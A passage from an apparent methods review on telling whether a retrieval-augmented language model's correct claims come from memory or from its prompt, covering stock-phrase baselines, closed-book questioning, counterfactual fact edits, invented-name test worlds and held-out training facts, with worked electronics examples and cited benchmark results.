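This test gives better evidence of learning than PKP, because the models could not copy the answers from a retrieved document. But fine-tuning might have made them better at choosing among options in general, and running the same models on an unrelated MMLU subject would help to rule that out. The 72B model scores 11 points higher than the original 7B model on this test, but lower on PKP.

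### Stock phrases that count as knowledge

The spectrum analyzer's reference describes a modular architecture and a power supply with voltage regulation and filtering. Neither detail appears in the request or the manufacturer's text. A model that includes both gets credit for two correct claims absent from the prompt, but it could make the same claims about almost any electronic device.

The fine-tuned models trained on thousands of GPT-4o's references and could easily have learned which statements usually appear in them. Bhushan and colleagues warn of a related effect, in which a model trained on one fixed answer per question picks up spurious patterns in the answers. The electronics study also used one fixed reference per request.

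Learning the expected answering style can change scores a lot. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B answered questions about Torch Hub, a library of machine-learning models, without documents. It scored 0% before fine-tuning on questions and answers from the same field and 85% afterward. They attribute the original model's poor results to an answering style that didn't match the correct answers, and say this kind of fine-tuning mostly helps a model align its style and become familiar with the field. The 85-point rise therefore can't be taken as a measure of new facts learned.

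A steady PKP does not rule out stock content either. A model that has learned to call every design modular will do so whatever documents it receives, so PKP would stay much the same across conditions.

Generic text can score well in other fields, such as radiology. In *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction*, Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) gave every patient the most common report. On the OpenI collection of chest X-rays, this scored 0.649 on GREEN, a metric that uses a language model to compare findings and errors. The best of the trained models they compared scored the same. On another collection, MIMIC-CXR, the most common report scored only 0.188 and the best model 0.320, so how much credit generic text gets depends heavily on the test set.

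Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, found that models trained to write obvious or repetitive statements could exceed 80% factual precision without giving any substantial information. Their remedy starts from a list of claims that are true of nearly anything in the field, such as "is a person" for biographies. It weights each claim c in an answer by how surprising it remains once one of those obvious claims h is known:

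weight(c) = the smallest value of −log P(c given h) over all h in the list

A claim that follows from an obvious one has a probability near 1 and a weight near zero. For electronics, the list of obvious claims might include "the system has a power supply". CORE then selects a set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another, which also removes repetition. But a person or a language model has to list the obvious claims beforehand, and the patterns in a particular set of synthetic references may be hard to anticipate.

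### Scoring against another project's reference

An evaluator could instead measure how much of each answer is generic by scoring it against the reference for a different subject. If a description of a spectrum analyzer agrees with the reference for a battery charger, the shared claims contain little information specific to spectrum analyzers.

Researchers already use mismatched pairs to interpret similarity scores. *BERTScore* (2019) computes a baseline b from a million pairs of random sentences and rescales each score as (score − b) / (1 − b). In *RECOM* (2026), a study of answers to Reddit questions, mismatched pairs had a raw BERTScore of 84.2%. Real pairs scored 85.3 to 86.6%, so these seemingly excellent scores were only 1.1 to 2.4 points above chance.

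Applying this idea to PKP is a proposal, and Oestreich and colleagues did not test it. It would work as follows:

1. Label each claim against its own prompt, keep the claims that the prompt lacks, and fix those labels.
2. Give each answer the reference of a different test item.
3. Ask the judge which of the kept claims the wrong reference supports.
4. Repeat with several other references and average the results.

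The baseline has the same denominator as PKP:

shuffled PKP = claims absent from the prompt that another item's reference supports / claims absent from the prompt

Suppose another project's reference supports 12 of the tally's 48 claims: 9 of the 20 correct ones and 3 of the 28 others. Shuffled PKP is then 12/48, or 25%. It is more useful to count the 11 correct claims that only the right reference supports. They make up 23% of the 48, so nearly half of the original 42% comes from claims that the other project's reference also supports.

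Comparing shuffled PKP before and after fine-tuning would be the most informative. PA-RAG raised PKP by 24 points with relevant documents. If shuffled PKP also rose by 20 points, most of the gain would come from content that suits many projects. If shuffled PKP hardly changed, the model would have become better at adding details specific to the device.

Fixing the prompt labels in the first step matters because TriFEX's judge lists as little evidence as possible. If it attributed a claim to the right reference and left out the user's message, swapping the reference could make it attribute the claim to the message instead, and the claim would no longer be counted. The baseline would also include the judge's false matches, which is an advantage because the ordinary PKP includes them too. The substitute references should be about as long as the originals, since a longer text supports more claims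 by chance.

The choice of substitute reference affects what the baseline removes. A random reference would mainly remove statements that suit any electronics project. A reference for another data converter would also share real facts about converters, and treating those as stock content would penalise a model for stating them. Reporting results with both would give a range. Even a random reference cannot separate empty phrases from true and useful facts that apply to most devices, such as the need to filter a noisy power supply.

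To check a suspicious claim, an evaluator can compare how often the model makes it when the reference includes it and when the reference does not. Corbière and colleagues did this for CT-CHAT, a model that describes chest scans. CT-CHAT reported atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, in 57% of the scans whose reference mentioned the condition and in 49% of those whose reference did not. For a second model, NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%, which suggests that it responded much more to the scan. If an electronics model listed medical imaging as a use for nearly every device, its correct answer for the spectrum analyzer would deserve as little credit as CT-CHAT's correct reports of atelectasis.

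## Testing the model with the facts removed from the prompt

PKP doesn't cover the 40 correct claims in the tally that the prompt also states. To find out how many of those facts the model knows, an evaluator has to run the model again with the facts removed from the prompt. Researchers call this a closed-book test, in which the model has to produce facts that the prompt doesn't state.

### Three versions of the prompt

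The simplest approach starts from the prompt the evaluator already has and runs the model three times:

1. with the full prompt;
2. with the user's message but no retrieved documents;
3. with the target facts deleted from the user's message as well.

Many evaluations, such as those in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, do no further tests after running the model without documents. This works because a short question rarely contains its own answer. Comparing runs with and without documents can also reveal that a model knows answers it fails to give when it has the documents. On one set of questions with deliberately misleading documents, accuracy was 8.1% with the documents and 25.8% without them.

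A project brief is different because the user states many of the facts. In the tally, 25 of the 40 overlapping facts are in the user's message, and the other 15 are only in the retrieved documents. Removing the documents therefore makes the test closed-book for only those 15. If the new answer includes 9 of them, the model can evidently produce those 9 without the documents. It may also be able to produce the other 6 but have left them out. The run doesn't test the model's recall of the 25 facts still in the message.

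Redaction, the deletion of the target facts from the message, is meant to close this gap, but it is hard to do well. For *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) built a dataset called AttriWiki from Wikipedia passages and had GPT-4o mini remove chosen names from them. They told it to delete every variant of the name, including nicknames and unambiguous pronouns, and to repair the grammar without leaving a blank. In their example, "United Kingdom" is removed from a passage about Winston Churchill, so "a British statesman" becomes "a statesman" and "Britain" becomes "the nation". But the passage still mentions Churchill, Oxfordshire and the Second World War, so a model could easily work out the country.

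A deleted number can also be worked out from another number left in the prompt. Deleting "12-bit" from a brief does little if the brief also says that the converter distinguishes 4,096 levels, since 2¹² is 4,096.

Removing every clue can leave the model unable to tell which device it should describe. Without the converter's specifications, the spectrum analyzer request is little more than "design a spectrum analyzer". A model might reasonably choose a 14-bit converter with two channels, which would disagree with the reference even if the model knew everything about the 12-bit converter. If the evaluator also deletes "spectrum analyzer", no task is left. Redaction works better for biographies, where the person's name is usually enough to identify the subject.

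### A separate question for each fact

The evaluator can avoid this problem by asking about each fact separately instead of using the original task. For the converter, the evaluator could ask, "What is the maximum sampling rate of the ADC12QJ1600-Q1?" The part number identifies the chip, so the question doesn't need the rest of the brief. The evaluator would have to take the part number from the retrieved document, because the reference doesn't include it.

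However, a model that has never seen the datasheet could guess the resolution and sampling rate in this question from the part number, which contains "12" and "1600". One way to check is to ask the model about an invented part number with "14" in place of "12". If it answers that the resolution is 14 bits, it is probably guessing from the part number.

Some facts can't be turned into a fair question. For example, a model can't know whether the user's project uses mains or battery power unless the user says so. The evaluator should mark such facts as untestable, because marking them as unknown to the model would understate what it knows.

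Benchmarks of parametric knowledge have useful rules for writing these questions. In FACTS Parametric, the memory test from the FACTS Leaderboard, Cheng and colleagues ask for one fact per question, with one correct answer that does not change over time. The answer must be short, such as a name or a number, and they exclude yes-or-no questions because a model can guess the answers. The answer must also appear in Wikipedia, so that it was probably in the model's training data.

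*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar benchmark of 1,000 questions, selected from an earlier OpenAI set and corrected. One question is which university awarded David Hibbett's bachelor's degree. The model receives no source text or search tool. Models with tools score almost 100%, so the benchmark measures memory only when the tools are switched off.

Haas and colleagues also specify how close a numerical answer must be. Small counts and identifiers must be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and very large ones by about 5%. An electronics test would need similar rules, with an exact match for a value like 12 bits and perhaps some tolerance for power draw.

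### Scores on closed-book benchmarks

The latest official scores for both benchmarks are from December 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on FACTS Parametric. The table shows its result with those of three OpenAI models.

| Model | Correct, all questions | Declined | Correct, when it answered |
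|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 77.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 49.6% |

Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five open-weight models had all failed to answer, and Haas and colleagues also favoured questions that leading models got wrong. The benchmarks therefore consist mostly of obscure facts, and scores on them are not estimates of how much of Wikipedia a model knows.

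GPT-5 mini's low score also comes partly from declining two-thirds of the questions, some of which it might have answered correctly. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page of the research group Epoch AI, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the bare questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction to give a single best guess, with no penalty for being wrong, and the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. A knowledge test should probably include such an instruction, although it will also produce more lucky guesses.

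Newer models have results on other tests. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports a 4.2% rate for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. It was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining to answer more often, so the rate doesn't measure how much the model knows.

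An evaluator can't determine from any of these benchmarks whether a model knows the 40 facts in the tally. A high score makes it more plausible that the model knows them, but the evaluator still has to ask the model about those facts.

### Deciding that a fact is known

A model could give a correct reply by luck or a wrong one because of the question's wording or random sampling. The evaluator therefore has to decide how many ways to word each question, how many times to repeat it, and how many correct replies are enough.

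AttriWiki uses three prompt formats to test whether a model can recall each name. For King Henry III, the first is a dialogue in which Alice can't remember who was king of England during the Battle of Evesham and Bob is about to tell her. The second is the same question, asked directly. The third is the Wikipedia passage, cut off just before Henry's name first appears. Brink and colleagues count a name as known if the model produces it, or a close synonym, in any of the three formats. Roughly half of the names counted as known for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

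Accepting any success is a lenient rule. Suppose that each format brings out a known fact 70% of the time and that a model guesses an unknown fact correctly 10% of the time. If the results are independent, the choice of rule makes a large difference:

| Successes required | Known facts that pass | Unknown facts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of three | 78% | 3% |
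| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

The lenient rule suited Brink and colleagues because they needed examples in which only the passage could have supplied the answer. A name that the model could produce without the passage would have spoiled such an example, whereas wrongly labelling a name as known did less harm. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem for an evaluator who wants to credit a model with knowledge, and that evaluator should require at least two successes. Someone checking whether a model still retains private data should use the lenient rule.

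Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a stricter standard. They ask four questions about each fact and collect eight replies to each. A question's grade is:

grade = correct replies / (correct replies + incorrect replies)

A fact counts as known if the model's grade is above 0.5 on all four questions. The formula leaves out replies that are partly correct or don't attempt an answer. These were rare in the study, but a model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would get a perfect grade. For models that often decline, the evaluator should also set a minimum number of attempts.

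Two of the four questions ask about the fact in Wikipedia's order, such as where Oasis played their first gig. The other two reverse it and ask which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Each direction has two wordings. Calderon and colleagues compared the wordings in 104 statistical tests and found no significant differences overall, but direction did matter. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Asking in both directions may therefore reveal more than rewording the same question. Reversing doesn't always work, though, because the reversed question may have more than one correct answer. For instance, several converters could have four channels and 12 bits.

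Repeated samples give only partial protection against guessing. A model that picks at random between two equally likely answers will get at least five out of eight samples right 36% of the time. With four equally likely answers, this falls to about 3%. But a model that outputs "12 bits" for every converter will get all eight samples right whenever the answer is 12.

A guessing baseline can expose this habit. The evaluator asks the question without naming the chip, or about other chips, and records how often the model gives the same answer. The baseline is not necessarily one divided by the number of options. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) asked five models whether claims were supported or refuted, without showing them any evidence. Accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. But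 the published figures imply that roughly 70% of the claims in ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about climate, had the same label. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.72 on that set, about the same as always giving that label.

With a baseline g, the evaluator can estimate the share of facts that the model really knows:

known share = (share answered correctly − g) / (1 − g)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction for a test that never misses a known fact. If a model answers 30 of 40 questions correctly and would correctly guess a fifth of the ones it doesn't know, the estimated share of facts it knows is (0.75 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 69%, which is about 27 or 28 facts instead of 30.

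### Known facts and stated facts

Suppose the model correctly answers separate questions about 30 of the 40 overlapping facts in the tally. Ignoring the correction for guessing, the evaluator can then sort the 60 correct claims by whether the prompt states the fact and whether the model can recall it.

| | Stated in the prompt (40) | Absent from the prompt (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled closed-book | 30: known, but the model may still have copied them | Up to 20: memory is the likeliest source |
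| Not recalled | 10: probably copied | Any that remain: guesses, inferences, or facts that the question failed to bring out |

The model has therefore shown knowledge of up to 50 of the 60 facts. SK counts only 20 of these because it leaves out the facts that the prompt states. The true number may be lower than 50, since the model may have guessed or inferred some of the 20 claims that the prompt lacks. Also asking separate questions about those 20 would help settle the number. If the model could recall only 16 of them, it would have shown knowledge of 46 facts.

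The test also distinguishes model A from model B in the earlier example. A should recall all 40 overlapping facts, while B should miss all but those it guesses correctly.

The results also narrow the range for m, the number of correct claims that came from memory, which previously ran from 20 to 60. If the model really doesn't know the 10 facts it failed to recall, it must have got them from the prompt, so the upper limit falls to 50. The lower limit stays at 20 because the model could have copied the other 30 too.

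### Facts stored but not recalled

The new upper limit depends on the assumption that a model doesn't know what it fails to recall. Calderon and colleagues tested this assumption on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and more than 4 million replies. They distinguish between storing a fact and knowing it. A model counts as having stored a fact if, given the Wikipedia text that leads up to the answer, it can either complete the sentence or answer a direct question. It counts as knowing the fact only if it correctly answers all four of the separate questions, which come without the surrounding text.

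GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately. When they could reason before answering, they still missed 11 to 12%.

Most of the failures that reasoning corrected involved facts the models had already stored. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that models trained to reason could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. Since the question about each fact took only one step to answer, Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helped the models retrieve facts they had already stored.

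Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure ones. A closed-book test is therefore most likely to underestimate a model on specialist facts, such as the details of a particular converter.

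The two definitions account for some of the gap. A fact counts as stored after one success in two attempts but as known only after four successes out of four. A model that passed each of the four questions 90% of the time, independently, would pass all of them only 66% of the time. The leading text can also contain clues, although Calderon and colleagues chose answers meant to be hard to guess. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 still failed to recall about 17% of the facts it had stored when the questions kept the original direction.

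This matters for RAG because a prompt resembles the leading text in these experiments. A brief about a spectrum analyzer and a document about its test board surround each fact with related details, which may help the model recall it. The same model might fail when it sees only the question. An evaluator can test for this by asking each failed question again, preceded by a redacted version of the original prompt. The redacted prompt may again give clues to the answer, so it makes sense to report the two results separately. The model should also have the same opportunity to reason in the closed-book test as it had when writing the original answer.

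If the model recalls 4 of the 10 failed facts in this way, the estimate of what it knows rises from 50 to 54, and so does the upper limit on m. The other 6 are more likely to have been copied from the prompt, but the model may have stored them too, and none of the prompts elicited them.

### Facts that the model knows but copies

Passing a closed-book test doesn't show that a model relied on memory when the fact was in its prompt, since a model can know a fact and still copy it. Some evidence suggests that models usually do. Brink and colleagues trained a classifier on models' internal states, and it attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage when both memory and the passage could have supplied them. At that rate, the model would have copied about 26 of the 30 recalled facts in the tally.

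To learn what the model does when it can use either the prompt or its own memory, the evaluator has to leave a version of the fact in the prompt and check whether the answer follows it. More closed-book questions can't show this, because they remove the text the model might have copied.

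## Replacing facts in the prompt and controlling what the model was trained on

A counterfactual edit replaces one fact in the prompt with another plausible value and changes nothing else. The evaluator checks which value appears in the answer. In the spectrum analyzer item, the user's message and the retrieved document both describe a 12-bit converter. If the evaluator changes this to 14 bits and the answer says "14-bit", the model either copied the new figure or happened to guess it.

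### Editing one copy or both

The prompt contains two copies of the resolution, so the evaluator can edit the document, the user's message or both.

| Text changed to "14-bit" | Answer says 14-bit | Answer says 12-bit | Answer gives neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document only | Copied from the document | Copied from the user's message, or recalled | Left out, perhaps because the two texts disagree |
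| User's message only | Copied from the message | Copied from the document, or recalled | Left out, perhaps because the two texts disagree |
| Both | Copied from the prompt | Recalled, or inferred from a clue in the prompt | Left out, or a wrong guess |

If one copy of the value in the prompt still says 12 bits, a "12-bit" answer is not evidence that the model used its memory. Editing a single copy shows only which part of the prompt the model follows. To test whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory, the evaluator has to change every trace of the old value, including clues such as the 4,096 levels or the "12" in the part number.

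Editing both copies means the model reads the false value twice, and repetition can push it toward that value. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the capital. In the Pythia family, repeating the statement once made models of every size prefer the false capital in 85 to 97% of cases. An evaluator can avoid the repetition by deleting the fact from the user's message and editing it only in the document.

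Two further runs help interpret the results. Running the unedited prompt shows whether the model mentions the resolution at all, and asking a closed-book question shows whether it can give a value from training alone. Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never gave a book's real author when the prompt named a false one. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also couldn't name the real author without the false statement, so their answers may not show strong reliance on the prompt.

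In the tally, the model recalled 30 of the 40 overlapping facts closed-book. Suppose the evaluator edits one of these 30 facts per run, changing every copy of it in the prompt. Editing all 30 at once would make the prompt describe a different instrument. The answer gives the edited value for 24 facts, the original value for 4 and neither for 2.

### Two experiments from 2024

*Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (Farahani and Johansson, 2024) studied ATLAS, a model trained together with its search component. The study kept only facts that ATLAS got right both with and without a supporting passage. When the passage said that Milan became the capital of Sweden in 1634, ATLAS answered "Milan" with a probability of 0.95. When it said that Milan became the capital of Italy, ATLAS answered "Stockholm", so it was not simply repeating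 whatever city the passage mentioned.

They measured the balance between the two answers as a log ratio:

Y = log [P(replacement value given the context) / P(true value given the context)]

The effect of the edit is Y with the edited passage minus Y with the original. It is large if the model copies from the passage and small if it answers from memory. ATLAS mostly copied, but Farahani and Johansson point out that it was trained with passages of varying quality, so an ordinary language model with documents pasted into its prompt might behave differently.

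In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested such models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other subjects. They varied the size of the edit, for example by multiplying a number by a factor from 0.1 to 10. The table shows what three of the six models did when their own answer was right and the document was wrong.

| Model | Followed the document | Kept its own answer | Neither |
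|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |

Llama 3 followed the document less often than GPT-4o, but it also kept its own answer less often, which is why the last column needs reporting.

The models followed small edits more often than large ones. GPT-4o answered from memory that the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for a certain use was 20 mg, whereas the source gave 30 mg. When the document was edited to say 45 mg, GPT-4o gave that figure, but it went back to 20 mg when the document said 3, 12 or 300 mg. Models also followed the document less often when they had assigned a high probability to the answer they gave from memory.

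When Wu and colleagues added four more documents that resembled the question, GPT-4o followed the edited document 38% of the time, down from 58%. Some of the added documents may have contained the original value, which would have given the model another copy to use.

### Why the rates vary so much

Newer models can follow an edit even more often. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) placed one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Gaps in the models' knowledge of obscure facts explain little of this, because four of the five models tested followed at least 94% of the edits to facts about the most popular subjects.

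The rates fell in another condition, where the conversation began with the model's own answer and the user then presented the false sentence as a new source that disagreed with it. With the same questions and edits, Claude followed the false sentence 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 followed it 84.0% of the time.

How well a passage is edited also affects how often models follow it. Jeripity Venkata compares two older studies with apparently opposite results. In one, researchers swapped a name in an existing passage, and models ignored the new name about 47% of the time. In the other, models followed about 96% of fluent passages written around the false answer. A simple swap can leave details that still fit the original, as when a passage edited to describe a 14-bit converter still gives 4,096 levels, the number for 12 bits. Fouilhé and colleagues likewise found that all 31 of their models followed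 a fluent passage more often than a single false sentence, by a median of 19 points.

The wording of the prompt can reverse the result. Qwen3-14B never gave the real capital when the prompt had a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. A following rate therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. For the spectrum analyzer, the evaluator should edit the real project brief, because a short question about the converter could give a very different rate.

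Longer answers can also mention the disagreement, which the three outcomes leave out. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, started from 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that each of five models had answered correctly at least 80% of the time. They had a language model write documents supporting a wrong answer. In multiple-choice tests with these documents and two older sets, only about a third of responses flagged the conflict.

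They also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the false claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 was more likely than the others to refuse. As the documents became more plausible, the share of responses that flagged a problem fell from nearly all to roughly a quarter. An evaluator who searches answers for "14-bit" would misread a sentence like "the brief specifies 14 bits, but this converter has 12", so answers that repeat a false claim to correct it need a separate category.

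### Disagreement is a special case

Brink and colleagues raise a more basic objection to knowledge-conflict experiments, arguing that they "conflate provenance with conflict resolution". Editing a fact in the prompt shows which source the model follows when the prompt and its memory disagree, but the evaluator wants to know which source supplied the answer when they agreed.

The source of a fact when the prompt is edited can differ from its source in the original answer, in either direction. A model might normally recall the resolution, compare it with the prompt and use the prompt's figure only if the two differ. It would then follow all 24 edits in the tally even though it had recalled all 24 original facts. Another model might normally copy from the prompt but reject any figure that clashes with its memory. The 4 original facts that it kept under editing would then have come from the prompt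 in the original answer. Strictly speaking, then, the edits don't narrow the range for m, the number of correct claims that came from memory.

The objection is weaker for facts the model doesn't know, because editing them creates no conflict with memory. For the 10 facts in the tally that the model failed to recall, following the edit is good evidence that it had also copied the original value. The remaining doubt is whether it had stored these facts despite failing to recall them.

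Even when the model already knows a fact, editing it in the prompt can show whether the prompt affects the answer. The benchmark in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) fixes each question and changes only the context, which may be right, missing, wrong or a mixture of right and wrong, so any change in the score must come from the context. If changing "12-bit" to "14-bit" in the prompt makes the same change in the answer, the model evidently takes the resolution from the prompt. It could still have recalled the original figure from memory, but only if it also checked the prompt and switched sources when the two differed. Models do sometimes notice such differences. In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user.

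Brink and colleagues' own results also suggest that copying under conflict is not an entirely different process from other copying. Their classifier for telling copying from recall was trained only on data without conflicts, so it should have failed on examples with conflicts if the process were entirely different. It scored 0.77 to 0.81 on those examples, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 on test data like its training data, where 1 is perfect. The lower scores may reflect some difference in the process, although the two datasets also differ in other ways.

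An evaluator could also use edits of different sizes to estimate how often the model copies a figure that matches its memory. Suppose a set of documents gives power draws, and the evaluator raises them by 5%, 20%, 100% and 900%. If the model follows 95%, 90%, 70% and 20% of these edits respectively, the trend suggests that it would usually copy an unedited figure too. This assumes that the trend continues to the point where the prompt and memory match exactly, and it works only for quantities that can vary smoothly. Following a small, plausible edit is fairly strong evidence of copying. Keeping the original value is good evidence that the model knows the fact, but weaker evidence that it recalled the fact in the unedited run.

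### When following the edit is right

If a user asks for a 14-bit converter, the project description should specify one, because the resolution is a requirement the user is entitled to set. A model that wrote "12-bit" because it remembered a similar design would have failed the task. If the retrieved document still describes a 12-bit board, a good answer might add that the board doesn't meet the requirement.

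Reference-based scores get this case wrong because the reference still lists 12 bits, so a model that correctly follows the edited request gets a lower precision score. The evaluator should either edit the reference as well or leave these runs out of the precision score.

When a document contradicts the model's memory, the right behaviour depends on which is correct. A revised specification should override memory, but *Don't Pick a Winner* opens with two bad answers, one faithful to a joke in a forum thread and the other to a satirical article. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* counts resistance to false documents as success, and its training method raised accuracy with misleading documents from 8.1% to 37.3%. Someone building a system that must stick to its documents might consider the same change a fault.

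Instructions can specify whether a model should rely on the prompt or its own knowledge, though models obey them imperfectly. When Jeripity Venkata told models to use their own knowledge, the rate at which they followed the facts in the prompt fell from nearly 100% to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that conflicting passages lowered accuracy on tasks where models were instructed to ignore them. Telling a model to use its own knowledge can bring out knowledge it would otherwise not use, but it changes the behaviour that the evaluator set out to measure. It therefore makes sense to report the rate without treating it as good or bad, separately for requirements and for facts about the world, and to include the instructions.

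### Facts that the model cannot have learned

Controlling what the model was trained on avoids some of these difficulties, because the evaluator knows in advance what the model could have learned. The easiest control is to use facts that became public only after training ended. If such a fact appears in the model's output, it must have come from the prompt, a guess or an inference.

Wu and colleagues took their news questions from articles published between 15 and 25 March 2024. The six models answered 6 to 11% correctly without the articles and 91 to 97% with them, so they needed the articles for most of their correct answers. The correct answers without the articles may be partly luck, but recent articles can also contain older facts that a model could have seen in training. One sample question asks how many points a basketball player scored in March 2023, a year before the articles appeared.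 The relevant date is therefore when the fact became public. Similarly, a model could know the resolution of a converter launched last month from older datasheets if its predecessor had the same resolution.

Invented facts remove the uncertainty about dates. *Encode Once, Answer Many* uses short passages about people, organisations and places with made-up names, after checking that the original model answers questions about them at chance level. Chance isn't always zero, since a model that answers "12-bit" for every converter will sometimes be right about an invented one. If closed-book accuracy is above the guessing baseline, either the facts have leaked into the training data or the questions contain clues.

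Published test sets eventually leak into training data. MuSiQue, a 2021 set of questions that each draw on several documents, was designed so that models could not answer without the text. By 2025, Llama 3.3 70B scored more than 26% without any documents, according to *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025). That score is a form of F1 based on the words an answer shares with the correct one. As a remedy, *SynthWorlds* offers a program that can generate new invented worlds cheaply, so that evaluators can replace a test set once it has circulated.

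### Parallel real and invented worlds

If a model does badly on a test made up only of invented facts, the evaluator can't tell whether it lacked the background knowledge it usually relies on or whether the questions were just hard. Gu and colleagues therefore built two collections of more than 6,000 documents each, with the same sentences and the same links between facts. The first uses real names and the second uses invented ones. In the second, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, and if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale.

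They call the difference in performance the knowledge advantage gap:

gap = score with real names − score with invented names

One question asks for the namesake of the city where the actor Ryan Reynolds was born, so answering it requires identifying first the city (Vancouver) and then its namesake (George Vancouver). Across 1,200 such questions, models given no documents had an F1 of about 20 with real names and almost 0 with invented ones. The near-zero score confirms that the models could not guess the invented answers.

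A single search before answering widened the closed-book gap by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while alternating between searching and reasoning narrowed it by 5.2 and 10.3 points. When Gu and colleagues gave the models all the necessary documents along with some distracting ones, the scores with invented names were as good or better. They concluded that search was a main cause of the remaining gap, because the search system, which also uses a language model, found fewer of the right documents in the invented world. A gap measured on a whole RAG system can therefore reflect the search component as well as the answering model's memory.

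Familiar names can also help without supplying the answer. For *MemoReason* (2026), Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues wrote 1,200 questions about 100 Wikipedia introductions and paired each with ten versions in which they replaced the names, dates and numbers. All nine models did worse on the invented versions when the question required reasoning and its answer depended on the replaced details. The largest drop was 15.7 points, for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required inference. But when models failed a question about an invented version, they rarely gave the real-world answer. The difference between the two scores therefore measures the benefit of familiarity, which includes more than answers recalled from memory.

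Realistic replacements take a lot of work. Tighidet and colleagues searched Wikipedia and the web to check that the new names did not already exist. They also wrote rules for each document so that casualty figures still added up to the stated total, events stayed in order and lifespans stayed realistic. Annotation took around two hours per document. An invented converter would need similar rules linking its resolution to its number of levels, and its channels and sampling rate to its total data rate. Without them, a model could reject the invented figures as impossible, and the test would measure the model's arithmetic.

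### Teaching some facts and holding others out

A researcher who can train the model can decide which facts it learns. The simplest design starts with a list of facts that the model doesn't know and divides it at random. One half goes into the training data and the other half stays out. The model answers closed-book questions about both halves before and after training, and the estimate of what it learned is:

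learned = (after − before, taught facts) − (after − before, held-out facts)

Suppose accuracy on the taught facts rises from 10% to 70%, and on the held-out facts from 10% to 25%. The model cannot have learned the held-out facts, so their 15-point rise must come from something else, such as better guessing or a more suitable style of answer. Subtracting it from the 60-point rise on the taught facts leaves a 45-point gain from learning the facts. This works only if the held-out facts can't be inferred from the taught ones. For example, a model that learns about the four-channel version of a converter could easily guess the specifications of the two-channel version.

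*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test whether models memorize false answers they produced during training. It compares recall just before the model produces such an answer with average recall afterwards, and uses a held-out set to control for general changes in confidence. Each dataset has 3,609 training questions and 1,000 test questions.

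Held-out facts need to match the taught ones in style as well as difficulty. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes training models on documents about invented events and then testing them on the facts in those documents. Accuracy improved, but some of the results suggest that the models were relying on the general character of the fictional data instead of the individual facts. The PKP gains of the fine-tuned electronics models could have the same cause. To check, a researcher could generate descriptions of 200 invented converters with one prompt, teach the model about 100 of them and test it on all 200. Learning stock phrases would improve the scores on the taught and held-out converters about equally.

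The form of the training text also affects how much a model learns from it. In the *FictionalQA* experiments, models improved least when they trained on structured lists of facts, and they memorised more from varied documents. A model may therefore fail a closed-book question about a fact that was in its training data, so including a fact in training does not guarantee that the model can recall it.

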